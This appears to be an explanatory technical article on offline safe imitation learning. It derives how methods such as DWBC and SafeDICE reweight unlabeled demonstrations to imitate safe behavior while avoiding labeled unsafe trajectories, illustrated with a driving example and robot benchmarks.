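# Offline safe imitation learning from labeled unsafe demonstrations

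## What is the learner given, and what is it asked to do?

Imitation learning trains a program to act by having it copy recorded behavior, without a numerical reward. In offline training, the program learns only from the recordings and cannot try actions out before it is deployed. Safe imitation learning requires the program to copy the competent behavior in the recordings but not the dangerous behavior. In the version with labeled unsafe demonstrations, someone has marked a few recordings as unsafe. The rest, usually far more numerous, are unlabeled, and some of them are unsafe too.

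Suppose a carmaker has black-box recordings from a few dozen crashed cars and an archive of many thousand ordinary trips. Much of the archive is decent driving, but some drivers ran red lights or tailgated without crashing. Nobody has reviewed or scored the trips, or recorded how dangerous each one was from second to second. The carmaker wants a system that drives like the decent part of the archive. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) posed this problem, with accident recordings as one of its two motivating examples. The other was toxic chatbot output that users had reported. Unsafe examples like these accumulate without a deliberate effort to collect them, because accidents and complaints leave records.

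### States, actions, policies and costs

The formal description starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step. At each step, the world is in a state s (for example, the positions and speeds of the cars) and the agent takes an action a (such as steering or braking). The probability of the next state s′, written T(s′ | s,a), depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to finish, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory.

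Two further signals exist in the environment. The reward r(s,a) measures progress on the task, and a trajectory's return is its total reward, with later steps discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. The cost c(s,a) is zero or positive and counts violations of a safety constraint. In the navigation tasks that researchers use as benchmarks, a simulated robot incurs cost when it enters a marked hazard or touches an obstacle; in the locomotion tasks from the same collection it must respect a speed limit. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) combines the two signals into one problem:

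maximize E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t)] subject to E[Σ_t γ^t c(s_t,a_t)] ≤ b,

where b is the cost limit. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, allow several constraints at once, each with its own cost function and limit, but one is enough to follow the argument. The constraint bounds an average, so a policy can satisfy it while a minority of its runs go badly wrong. For that reason researchers also report the CVaR cost (conditional value at risk), which is the mean cost of the worst k% of runs. Jang and colleagues set k to 10 in their main results, and Burnwal and colleagues set it to 20.

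One more object does a lot of work in this field. The stationary distribution of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, define it in the usual way:

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to one. If we stop a run at a random moment, with early moments somewhat more likely than late ones, d(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and taking action a.

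Not every table of shares can come from a policy. A car cannot spend half its time on a bridge and no time on the roads that lead to it. The Bellman flow constraint expresses this requirement for every state s:

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ) ρ₀(s) + γ Σ_{s̄,ā} T(s | s̄,ā) d(s̄,ā),

where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. The time spent in a state must equal the share that comes from starting there plus the share that flows in from the states before it. Any distribution that meets the constraint belongs to a policy, and a division recovers that policy: π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_a′ d(s,a′). One can therefore look for a good distribution first and read the policy off afterwards, which is how SafeDICE proceeds.

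### What the two datasets contain

The learner receives a small set D_N of unsafe demonstrations and a large set D_U of unlabeled ones. (The papers mostly call unsafe demonstrations "non-preferred" and safe ones "preferred".) Jang and colleagues supplied 10 unsafe and 2,000 unlabeled trajectories for a simulated walking robot, and 80 unsafe and 5,000 unlabeled trajectories for a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The two sets are sometimes closer in size. SafeMIL, by Burnwal and colleagues, used 50 unsafe and 200 unlabeled trajectories.

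Jang and colleagues suppose that two policies produced all of this. A safe policy has the stationary distribution d_P, an unsafe policy has d_N, and the unlabeled data are a blend:

d_U = (1−α) d_P + α d_N.

The unsafe share α is the fraction of the unlabeled data that is unsafe. The learner is not given α; if it were, it could in principle subtract the unsafe part from d_U and rescale the rest.

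The equation holds only if the unsafe driving in the archive resembles the unsafe driving in the labeled recordings, in the same proportions, and nothing in the archive falls between safe and unsafe. Real archives may violate both conditions. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object to the second in particular and allow unlabeled trajectories to have any degree of cost.

The data contain no reward or cost for any step, and the learner cannot collect more data from the environment. It is also not given the limit b. The demonstrations must include the actions, so dashboard video without the positions of the pedals and steering wheel would not be enough. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) lists the need for recorded actions among SafeDICE's restrictions, along with the need for explicit unsafe labels and the inability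 to adapt online.

The labels are also coarse, because "unsafe" applies to a whole trajectory. A crash recording may contain twenty minutes of ordinary driving and three seconds of unsafe driving, so most of the state-action pairs in D_N can be ones that a careful driver would also produce. A method that learned to avoid every pair in D_N would learn to avoid safe actions too, such as stopping at junctions.

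From this material the learner must produce a policy whose stationary distribution is close to d_P. This task is very different from solving the CMDP directly. The learner is given neither costs nor the limit b, so it cannot check that its policy's cost stays below b, and any safety the policy has comes from the demonstrators it copies. Researchers find out how safe the policy is only after training, when they run it in a simulator that counts costs.

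### Why copying the archive is not enough

The simplest form of imitation is behavioral cloning (BC). It treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the recorded action as the correct answer, and fits the policy by maximizing the likelihood of those actions:

minimize over π: −E_{(s,a) from D_U} [log π(a|s)].

With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the minimizer is the policy π_U(a|s) = d_U(s,a) / Σ_a′ d_U(s,a′), which takes each action in a given state as often as it occurs in that state in the archive.

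The flow constraint shows how π_U behaves when it is run. Both d_P and d_N satisfy the constraint, since actual policies produced them from the same starting states. The constraint is linear in d, and the weights 1−α and α add up to one, so the blend d_U satisfies it too. d_U is therefore the stationary distribution of some policy, which by the division above is π_U. A perfect clone of the archive thus spends a share α of its time as the unsafe policy would, and its expected cost is (1−α) times the safe policy's cost plus α times the unsafe policy's. More data of the same kind does not help, because it only brings the clone closer to this blend.

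Even when the clone fails to brake as often as the drivers on average, more of its trips can include a failure. Suppose half of the drivers brake at every junction and the other half at none, and the state doesn't show which kind of driver is at the wheel. The clone then brakes at each junction with probability one half. Over ten junctions, the clone and the drivers both fail to brake at five on average, but the clone fails at one or more junctions on 99.9% of its trips, compared with half of the trips in the archive.

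Jang and colleagues show the effect in a small gridworld of six rooms, where the safe policy reaches the goal by heading right and the unsafe one by heading down. The clone takes both routes. On the walking robot, their clone of the unlabeled data had an average cost of 152, between the averages of 56 for the safe demonstrations and 378 for the unsafe ones, as expected from a mixture of the two. It violated the constraint in 22% of its runs. Its normalized return was above 98, on a scale where about 100 matches good task performance, so return alone would not have revealed the violations.

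In practice, a cloned policy does not match the recordings exactly. Seo and colleagues note the familiar problem that cloning is weak over long horizons because small errors carry the policy into states that the recordings do not cover, where it has less data to guide it and errs again. Fixing this separate problem would make the policy copy the recordings more faithfully, including the unsafe ones.

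An obvious fix for plain behavioral cloning is to count some recordings more than others. Weighted behavioral cloning multiplies the loss for each state-action pair by a weight w(s,a), or uses one weight for a whole trajectory. Plain cloning is the special case in which all weights are equal. Much of the field's research is about how to choose the weights without knowing which unlabeled recordings are safe.

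### Why both kinds of trajectory earn a high return

SafeMIL (Burnwal et al.) defines a safe trajectory as one that achieves a high return and satisfies all the constraints, and an unsafe trajectory as one that also achieves a high return but violates constraints.

The requirement keeps the labels informative. If the crashed drivers had also been lost, the labeled recordings would differ from the archive in two ways, and the learner could not determine from the data which difference the label referred to. It might learn to avoid wrong turns. When both kinds of driver arrive on time, only the cost distinguishes them.

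High return in the unlabeled trajectories also matters because the learner has no reward signal. It can learn to perform the task well only if the people or programs it copies did. Burnwal and colleagues name this dependence on many high-return trajectories as a key limitation of OSIL.

Jang and colleagues built their experimental data to fit the definition. For the locomotion and pole-balancing tasks, they trained one policy on reward alone and another on reward minus a penalty for cost, then recorded both. The walking robot's safe and unsafe trajectories have mean returns of 939.7 and 940.1, but the unsafe ones incur more than six times the cost. The exception is their button-pressing task, where safety and performance conflict. The safe policy earned a return of 8.3 and the unsafe one 21.9.

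For SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues filtered trajectories from the Datasets for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), keeping those above 50% of total reward. They labeled those in the lowest quarter of cost safe and those in the highest quarter unsafe. Both kinds therefore count as "high return", though they exceed the reward threshold by quite different margins.

| Task | Mean return, safe | Mean return, unsafe | Mean cost, safe | Mean cost, unsafe |
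|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,865 | 2,865 | 16 | 221 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 129 | 210 | 10 | 167 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,502 | 2,941 | 12 | 325 |
| Point robot, reach goals | 22.7 | 23.0 | 12 | 88 |

The gap on the first three tasks is expected because they reward an agent for moving fast and penalize it for moving too fast. A policy that perfectly recovered the ant's safe behavior would earn about 35% less than the unsafe demonstrations, so a lower return on such a task does not by itself indicate failure.

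### How this compares with other kinds of supervision

Offline safe reinforcement learning starts from much richer data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the common setup, in which the learner gets a fixed dataset of steps (s, a, s′, r, c), each with its reward and cost, from both safe and unsafe trajectories. These methods can address the CMDP directly by maximizing return under the cost limit while keeping the policy close to the behavior in the data. For a trajectory of a thousand steps, they get two thousand reward and cost values, while the imitation learner gets one label if the trajectory is marked unsafe and none otherwise.

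The learner is given so little information because the cost of each step can be hard to define. Burnwal and colleagues give surgical robotics and the toxicity of a chatbot's replies as examples, and argue that labeling a whole trajectory is easier. That seems right for accidents, where the outcome is plain even if investigators disagree about exactly when things went wrong. It is less obvious for violations that leave no trace, such as following too closely.

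In ordinary imitation learning with mixed data, the labeled demonstrations are good ones. For example, DemoDICE and discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning (DWBC), two methods from 2022, take a few demonstrations marked as good and a large unlabeled set. A good demonstration gives more guidance than an unsafe one because it shows what to do in the states it visits. An unsafe demonstration at best rules something out, so the learner must still find the right action in the unlabeled data. Jang and colleagues note that preference-based methods need labels for both good and bad examples, as does DExperts, a language-modeling technique that combines a model of good text with a model of bad text.

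More recent methods start from different data. Seo and colleagues assume one set of demonstrations that is known to be safe but may perform poorly, another that is known to perform well but may be unsafe, and unlabeled data that shows how the environment behaves. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a main dataset with no unsafe samples. It optionally adds up to 100 unsafe steps, and makes up for the shortage with a description of the constraint in ordinary language. A carmaker with an unsorted archive would have to remove the unsafe trips before using that method.

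### An example with three actions

A very small example lets us compare methods by hand. It has one state, a traffic light turning amber, and three actions. Only safe drivers sometimes brake, only unsafe drivers sometimes accelerate, and both sometimes coast. Half of the unlabeled data is unsafe (α = 0.5), but the learner does not know this.

The last column of the table below gives the density ratio x(s,a) = d_N(s,a) / d_U(s,a), which measures how over-represented a state-action pair is in the unsafe data relative to the unlabeled data. This example has one state and three actions, so division gives x directly. In realistic problems, states and actions are continuous and hardly any pair occurs twice, so researchers estimate x with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell unsafe pairs from unlabeled ones.

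| Action | Who takes it | d_P | d_N | d_U | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | safe drivers only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Coast | both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Accelerate | unsafe drivers only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |

The learner can estimate the columns for d_N, d_U and x from its two datasets. It has to recover the column for d_P.

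## How can weights recover the safe behavior hidden in unlabeled data?

The blend equation d_U = (1−α) d_P + α d_N contains one distribution for which the learner has no samples of its own, d_P. Solving for it gives

d_P = (d_U − α d_N) / (1−α).

Safe behavior is what remains of the unlabeled data after the unsafe part is subtracted and the rest is rescaled so that the shares add up to one. SafeDICE, a method by Jang and colleagues, tries to match this distribution.

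One cannot subtract recordings from recordings directly, since hardly any pair in D_N has an exact twin in D_U. Weights avoid the problem. Dividing both sides by d_U gives

d_P(s,a) / d_U(s,a) = (1 − α x(s,a)) / (1−α),

where x = d_N/d_U is the density ratio. Each unlabeled pair should therefore count in proportion to 1 − αx. Weighted behavioral cloning with these weights minimizes −Σ d_U (1 − αx) log π(a|s), and d_U (1 − αx) equals (1−α) d_P. The loss is thus the one that cloning the safe demonstrations directly would have, times a constant that does not move the minimum.

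By Bayes' rule, αx is the probability that a pair drawn from the unlabeled data came from the unsafe policy, so the weight is the probability that it came from the safe policy. At the amber light, braking gets a weight of 1, coasting 0.5 and accelerating 0. Because d_U is at least α d_N everywhere, the ratio x never exceeds 1/α, so the exact weights are never negative.

The weights also handle the coarse labels. The twenty minutes of ordinary driving in a crash recording look like ordinary driving in the archive, so x is close to 1 there and every action gets a weight close to 1−α. Because cloning compares actions only within a state, equal weights within a state leave the policy there unchanged.

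### Estimating the density ratio with a discriminator

To use the formula the learner needs x, which it can get from a discriminator c(s,a). The output lies between 0 and 1 and should be high for unsafe pairs. The standard loss is

−E_{(s,a) from D_N} [log c(s,a)] − E_{(s,a) from D_U} [log(1 − c(s,a))].

A single pair contributes −d_N log c − d_U log(1−c). Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives d_N/c = d_U/(1−c), and hence

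c = d_N / (d_U + d_N) = x / (1+x), so that x = c / (1−c).

An output of one half means the pair is equally common in both datasets, and an output of two thirds means it is twice as common in the unsafe one. The datasets' relative sizes do not matter, because each expectation is an average over its own dataset.

A simple choice of weight is 1−c, which puts the pairs in the right order but equals 1/(1+x), so it never reaches zero. A pair that only unsafe drivers produce has x = 1/α and keeps a weight of α/(1+α), which is one third when half of the archive is unsafe. At the amber light, the weights are 1 for braking, 1/2 for coasting and 1/3 for accelerating. Multiplying them by d_U and rescaling gives a policy that brakes 50% of the time, coasts 33% and accelerates 17%. This improves on the plain clone, which accelerates 30% of the time, but the policy will still accelerate at least once on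 84% of trips with ten such lights.

Given α, the correct weight can be computed from c as 1 − αc/(1−c). The formula needs α because the labeled data is unsafe. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) presents *WBCU*, an algorithm for the case in which the small labeled dataset comes from an expert. WBCU trains a classifier to tell expert pairs from the pooled data, converts the output into a density ratio, and uses that ratio as the weight, without needing the proportion of good data in the archive. With unsafe labels, the ratio must instead be multiplied by α and subtracted from 1.

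### How DWBC works in its original form

Discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning (DWBC) uses that proportion to train the discriminator. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, designed it for labeled expert demonstrations. They object that a standard discriminator would output 1 for every labeled pair and 0 for every unlabeled one, although some unlabeled pairs are good. This objection is too strong where the two datasets overlap, because the optimal output there is x/(1+x), which lies between 0 and 1. The objection does hold for a network flexible enough to memorize which recording each pair came from.

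Their remedy is positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier when the only labels are positive ones. Suppose that a fraction η of the unlabeled data is expert data. The classifier should be penalized for high outputs on the rest. Although that non-expert data isn't labeled as such, its contribution to the loss can be computed as the loss on all the unlabeled data minus η times the same loss on the expert data. This is the same subtraction identity used in the formula for d_P, applied to average losses instead of distributions.

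The discriminator in DWBC also receives an unusual input, log π(a|s), the log-probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action. Xu and colleagues motivate it with a case in which the labeled pairs come from late in the expert's runs, while the unlabeled expert pairs come from early on. The early states all look alike and none resembles the labeled data, so the discriminator cannot identify the expert pairs from state and action alone. A policy that already imitates the expert fairly well gives expert actions higher probability, so log π(a|s) helps the discriminator identify them.

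The policy then trains on both datasets. An unlabeled pair gets the weight 1/(1−q), where q is the discriminator's output, and a labeled expert pair gets a constant minus η/(q(1−q)). Xu and colleagues derive these weights by assuming that the policy is chosen to maximize the discriminator's loss. They relax the exact condition for that maximum because the effect of log π on the discriminator's output is unknown, so the weights are closer to a motivated heuristic than to an exact solution. They also clip q to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the least expert-looking unlabeled pair still counts at least one ninth as much as the most expert-looking one.

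Xu and colleagues set η to 0.5 on every dataset, and DWBC scored best on 27 of their 36 tasks. The true proportion of expert data was often far lower. Going by their dataset sizes, experts supplied about 12% of the unlabeled steps in one hopping-robot dataset and 0.3% in the corresponding dataset for a running robot. The mismatch probably did little harm because most of those datasets mix expert runs with random or poor ones, and expert and random movement hardly overlap. In that case, setting η too high only pushes the output for expert pairs up to its ceiling. Safe and unsafe drivers, by contrast, behave identically most of the time, so the same mismatch may do more harm with driving data.

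### The reversed form for unsafe labels

Jang and colleagues adapted DWBC to the present problem as a baseline for SafeDICE. They put the unsafe demonstrations in the place of the expert ones and call the result negative-unlabeled learning. The discriminator minimizes

η E_{D_N}[−log q] + E_{D_U}[−log(1−q)] − η E_{D_N}[−log(1−q)],

where q again takes s, a and log π(a|s) as inputs. A high output now means "unsafe". They also replaced the policy's weights. The unsafe demonstrations drop out of the policy's loss, since nobody wants to clone them, and each unlabeled pair gets the weight 1−q:

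minimize over π: −E_{D_U} [(1−q) log π(a|s)].

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues state what this discriminator converges to, but the calculation is short. Collecting the terms for one pair gives

−η d_N log q − (d_U − η d_N) log(1−q).

The two coefficients add up to d_U. Setting the derivative to zero gives η d_N/q = (d_U − η d_N)/(1−q), and therefore

q = η d_N / d_U = ηx, with weight 1 − ηx.

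Comparing this with the exact weight 1 − αx shows that η should equal α. The weighted data are then proportional to d_U − α d_N, the subtraction is exact, and the clone is the safe policy. Jang and colleagues describe η as the proportion of negative samples to unlabeled samples, which agrees with this result if that means the share of the archive that is unsafe. The number of labeled recordings divided by the number of unlabeled ones is a different quantity, and it is much smaller for the walking robot (10 against 2,000).

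The solution q = ηx holds only where ηx is below 1. Where η d_N exceeds d_U, the coefficient on log(1−q) changes sign and the loss falls without limit as q approaches 1. The weight 1−q then approaches zero, so training the discriminator in effect clips negative weights to zero without a separate step.

With a finite dataset, the same problem can appear at any η. The two terms on D_N combine into −η log(q/(1−q)), which has no lower limit. Since almost no unsafe pair recurs exactly in D_U, a network that memorizes the unsafe pairs can lower its loss indefinitely while learning nothing about x. Jang and colleagues add a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the output between similar inputs and so makes memorizing harder.

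The input log π is another source of error. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* points out that, with this input, the discriminator is not guaranteed to estimate the state-action distribution. For a fixed policy, log π(a|s) is a function of s and a, so a perfectly flexible discriminator would still learn ηx. During training, however, the policy keeps changing and the discriminator has limited flexibility, so it may learn to treat a low log-probability as a sign of danger. A safe but rare action could then receive less weight because it is rare, and the policy would choose it even less often.

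Other researchers have reversed DWBC differently. *UNIQ* (2024) keeps the same discriminator loss but uses the weight 1/q − 1. With q = ηx, this becomes (1−ηx)/(ηx), which grows without bound for pairs absent from the unsafe data. At the amber light with η = 0.5, nearly all the weight goes to braking. Even with q clipped as in the original method, the policy would brake 86% of the time and coast 13%, whereas safe drivers coast 40% of the time. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) trains two discriminators with this type of loss, one on good data and one on bad, and uses the difference between their outputs. Scores reported for "DWBC" in different papers can therefore come from different methods.

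### What a wrong η does

The traffic-light example shows the effect of η without any estimation error. Jang and colleagues searched over eight values of η, and the table below includes four of them (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8). The percentages are calculated from the formulas above, not measured in an experiment.

| Weights | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (plain cloning) | 30% | 40% | 30% |
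| 1−c, ordinary discriminator | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 1−ηx, η = 0.2 | 37.5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| 1−ηx, η = 0.4 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1−ηx, η = 0.5 (= α) | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 1−ηx, η = 0.6, negative weight set to 0 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| 1−ηx, η = 0.8, negative weight set to 0 | 79% | 21% | 0% |

For η = 0.2, the weights on the three actions are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Multiplying them by d_U gives 0.30, 0.32 and 0.18, and dividing these products by their sum, 0.8, gives the row in the table. For η = 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.2 and −0.6. Replacing the negative weight with zero and multiplying by d_U gives 0.30, 0.08 and 0.

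When η is below α, the subtraction removes only some of the unsafe behavior. What is left is still a blend of the two policies, with an unsafe share of

(α − η) / (1 − η).

With α = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the unsafe share is 37.5%. Since unsafe drivers accelerate 60% of the time, the clone accelerates 22.5% of the time. The formula also applies to problems with many states, where the clone behaves like a plain clone of an archive with this smaller unsafe share.

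When η is above α, the subtraction removes the unsafe action but also reduces behavior that both kinds of driver share. At η = 0.8, coasting falls from 40% to 21%. Losing shared behavior could reduce both return and safety in other states, such as those where the shared action keeps a robot upright, even though stopping more often at amber lights seems harmless. The flow constraint also generally fails once some weights are set to zero, so the policy visits states in different proportions from those in the weighted data.

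If safe and unsafe drivers had no actions in common, x would be either 0 or 1/α, and any η of at least α would recover the safe policy. When they do share actions, setting η above α introduces an error. Setting it below α leaves unsafe behavior in the policy in either case.

### The sensitivity test on the walking robot

Jang and colleagues tested the effect of η on the Walker task, the simulated walking robot in the Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) suite. They trained the reversed DWBC with η set to 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and also with an ordinary discriminator that has no η. They tracked return, average cost, the share of runs that violated the constraint, and CVaR cost over 1.2 million training iterations. They report that performance was very sensitive to η and that learning was unstable, with some runs degenerating into abnormal behavior. They show learning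 curves but no table of final scores by η.

These results partly fit the calculation. The four smallest values of η subtract at most a tenth of d_N from d_U, so they should give results close to the plain clone's unless the archive is nearly all safe. On this task, the plain clone's average cost lies about 30% of the way from that of the safe demonstrations to that of the unsafe ones, which suggests an unsafe share α of roughly 0.3. If α is near 0.3, η = 0.2 would leave an unsafe share of about 12%, while 0.4 and above would subtract too much. With the best η tested, the robot still violated the constraint in 11% of runs, half the plain clone's rate. An η somewhat below α would produce a similar result, but so would errors in the discriminator.

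Setting η too low cannot explain the degenerate runs, because this task's safe and unsafe policies earn the same high return, and any blend of them should too. The drop in return suggests overshooting or a problem with the discriminator's unbounded loss. Network training is probably not the only cause, because Jang and colleagues also found DWBC sensitive to η in their small gridworld, where only some settings brought the policy close to the safe route.

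The best η also changes with the unlabeled data. In another experiment on the same robot, Jang and colleagues varied the mix from 250 unsafe trajectories per 1,000 safe ones to 1,000 unsafe per 250 safe. Exact subtraction would need η = 0.2 for the first mix and 0.8 for the last.

For their comparisons, Jang and colleagues chose the η that performed best. Finding it requires running the candidate policies in the simulator and counting costs, which the offline setting rules out. Choosing η this way favors DWBC, and they cite the need for this search as a reason not to use DWBC where trials are expensive or dangerous.

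Xu and colleagues offer a way to compare policies without running them. They feed expert pairs and each candidate policy's log-probabilities into a trained discriminator, and on three tasks its outputs ranked nine policies by return almost correctly. This method would be hard to use for choosing η because it requires labeled good pairs, and each η produces its own discriminator with its own scale.

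The discriminator's loss is no better a guide to choosing η. At η = 0 the lowest achievable loss is zero, because a discriminator that always outputs 0 makes no errors, and for moderate η it is positive. Picking the η with the lowest loss would therefore select either plain cloning or a value so large that the loss is unbounded below. The η at which the loss becomes unbounded is more informative. It equals the smallest value of d_U/d_N over all pairs, which is 0.5 at the amber light and equals α whenever some behavior is exclusive to unsafe drivers. SafeDICE sets α to an estimate of this minimum and so avoids the search.

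## How does SafeDICE match the safe policy's distribution of states and actions?

Among the stationary distributions that some policy can produce, SafeDICE looks for the one closest to the safe policy's. It works on the whole distribution at once, whereas weighted cloning weights each state-action pair separately. Weighted cloning gives a low weight to a pair that looks unsafe, but the weight doesn't account for where the action leads.

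The "DICE" in SafeDICE stands for distribution correction estimation, a family of methods that estimate how much to weight each recorded state-action pair so that the data match a different policy's distribution. The weight, or correction, is w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d_U(s,a), where d is the new policy's distribution and d_U is the recorded data's.

### The matching problem

SafeDICE measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

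KL(d ‖ p) = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) log [d(s,a) / p(s,a)],

which is zero when d and p are equal and positive otherwise. The target p is the formula for the safe distribution from the previous section, so the problem is

minimize over d ≥ 0: KL(d ‖ (d_U − α d_N)/(1−α)), subject to the Bellman flow constraint.

The derivation treats α as known.

The order of the two distributions matters because the divergence is infinite if d assigns any probability to a pair that never occurs in the target, but finite if d only leaves out pairs that do occur. At the amber light, a policy that accelerates once in a thousand times has infinite divergence, while one that always brakes and never coasts has a divergence of 0.51.

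Splitting the logarithm shows what the problem demands of a policy. Let

r(s,a) = log [(1 − α x(s,a)) / (1−α)],

which is the logarithm of d_P/d_U. Then

−KL(d ‖ d_P) = E_d[r(s,a)] − KL(d ‖ d_U).

SafeDICE therefore maximizes the average of r, which acts as a reward, while staying close to the unlabeled data. The reward is positive for state-action pairs that are more common among safe drivers than in the archive, and negative for pairs that are less common. At the amber light, it is 0.69 for braking, 0 for coasting and minus infinity for accelerating.

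*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) had already solved a problem of this form for offline constrained reinforcement learning. That problem has recorded rewards and costs in place of r, and an adjustable coefficient on the divergence. SafeDICE follows the same steps, but its coefficient is fixed at 1 because both terms come from a single divergence.

A policy that matches d_P also copies how often the safe drivers do each thing, including things that are safe but slow. DexDICE, by Seo and colleagues, replaces this kind of distribution constraint with a support constraint, which keeps the policy within the states and actions that safe demonstrations cover but doesn't fix how often each one occurs.

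### From a constrained problem to a single minimization

The flow constraint is really one equation per state, and each contains transition probabilities T that the learner does not know. Lagrange multipliers remove the equations. For each state we introduce a number ν(s), which acts as a price on any gap between the time d spends in the state and the time that flows into it:

max over d ≥ 0, min over ν: E_d[r − log(d/d_U)] + Σ_s ν(s) [(1−γ)ρ₀(s) + γ Σ_{s̄,ā} T(s | s̄,ā) d(s̄,ā) − Σ_a d(s,a)].

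If d violates the constraint in any state, minimizing over ν can lower the total without limit, so the best d must satisfy the constraint in every state.

The next step is to regroup the sum. Instead of adding up ν(s) over all the ways of arriving in s, we credit each pair with the average ν of the states it leads to. The expression becomes

(1−γ) E_{s from ρ₀}[ν(s)] + E_{(s,a) from d}[A(s,a) − log(d/d_U)],

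where A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E_{s′}[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

T now appears only through an average over next states, and the recordings contain samples of those states. In reinforcement learning terms, ν is a value function, which scores a state by the rewards expected from it onward. A is an advantage, which is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state.

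The learner still has no samples from d. Substituting d = w d_U turns the second average into one over the unlabeled data:

(1−γ) E_{ρ₀}[ν(s)] + E_{d_U}[w(A − log w)].

Because the problem is convex, we may maximize over w first and minimize over ν afterwards. With ν held fixed, each pair has its own separate maximization. The derivative of w(A − log w) is A − log w − 1, and setting it to zero gives

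w(s,a) = exp(A(s,a) − 1).

At this value A − log w equals 1, so the term in the average reduces to w itself. What remains is

minimize over ν: (1−γ) E_{ρ₀}[ν(s)] + E_{d_U}[exp(A(s,a) − 1)].

Setting the derivative of this expression with respect to ν(s) to zero gives the flow constraint for the distribution w d_U. So minimizing over ν enforces the constraint, and the learner never needs T.

Jang and colleagues describe the result as a single convex minimization. This is accurate if ν is a table with one number per state, because A is linear in ν and the exponential is convex. On the robot tasks, a neural network represents ν, and the loss is not convex in the network's parameters, so training may not reach the minimum.

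The policy comes from weighted behavioral cloning, with w as the weight:

minimize over π: −E_{d_U}[w(s,a) log π(a|s)].

This last step also minimizes a KL divergence, but with the two distributions in the opposite order, so it penalizes the policy for leaving out actions with positive weight. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* that when the policy is a single bell curve over actions, the curve stretches to cover all of these actions, and its center can drift away from the best one. A few unsafe state-action pairs with too much weight could therefore shift the policy even in states where most of the weight is on safe actions.

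### The version used in training

The exponential makes the loss above unstable. A pair with an advantage of 20 gets a weight of about 180 million and swamps everything else in its batch. Jang and colleagues instead minimize a form taken from DemoDICE, the earlier method for labeled good demonstrations:

(1−γ) E_{ρ₀}[ν(s)] + log E_{d_U}[exp A(s,a)].

The logarithm comes from minimizing the original loss over a constant C added to every ν(s). Adding C raises the first term by (1−γ)C and lowers every advantage by the same amount. Substituting the best C back into the original loss gives the new loss, so the two have the same minimum value. In the gradient of the new loss, each pair is weighted by its share of the batch's total exp(A), so no weight exceeds 1.

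Since the best C is already built in, adding a constant to ν no longer changes the loss, and the solution is unique only up to such a constant. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) relies on the same property in a convergence proof for DemoDICE. A different constant multiplies all the weights exp(A) by a common factor. Jang and colleagues therefore divide by the average weight, a technique known as self-normalized importance sampling:

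minimize over π: −E_{d_U}[exp(A) log π(a|s)] / E_{d_U}[exp(A)].

The whole algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train an ordinary discriminator c(s,a) to tell unsafe pairs from unlabeled ones, with a gradient penalty.
2. Set α from the discriminator's outputs on the unlabeled data, low enough that the logarithm in r is defined for every pair, and compute r from x = c/(1−c).
3. Draw a batch of unlabeled steps and some starting states, and adjust ν to lower the loss.
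4. Compute exp(A) for the batch and adjust the policy by self-normalized weighted cloning.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

For the walking robot, Jang and colleagues repeated the last steps 1.2 million times with batches of 512. The unsafe demonstrations affect the policy only through the discriminator and α.

The definition of A requires an average over possible next states, but each recorded step contains just one. SafeDICE's loss uses that single state, which gives too much weight to actions with uncertain outcomes because the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo et al., 2025) lists this bias as a limitation of OptiDICE, the version of COptiDICE without cost constraints, whose loss has the same form. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where ν is 2 or one where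 it is −2, and γ is close to 1. The exact weight contains a factor of exp(0) = 1 for what follows, while single samples give an average factor of 3.8. The usual benchmarks would hardly reveal this error because simulated robots move almost deterministically, but it matters more in real traffic, where the same steering input can have very different outcomes.

### With exact estimates, the weights are those of DWBC

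Jang and colleagues present SafeDICE's use of stationary distributions as its essential difference from DWBC. However, both methods give the same policy if x is exact and α is the true unsafe share. Jang and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their equations.

The target is then d_P itself, which satisfies the flow constraint. Choosing d = d_P brings the divergence to zero, and no other distribution does as well. The correction is therefore

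w = d_P/d_U = (1 − αx)/(1−α),

which is proportional to 1 − ηx, the weight in the reversed DWBC, at η = α. The corresponding ν is the same in every state, −1/(1−γ). With that value A equals r + 1, and w equals exp(r).

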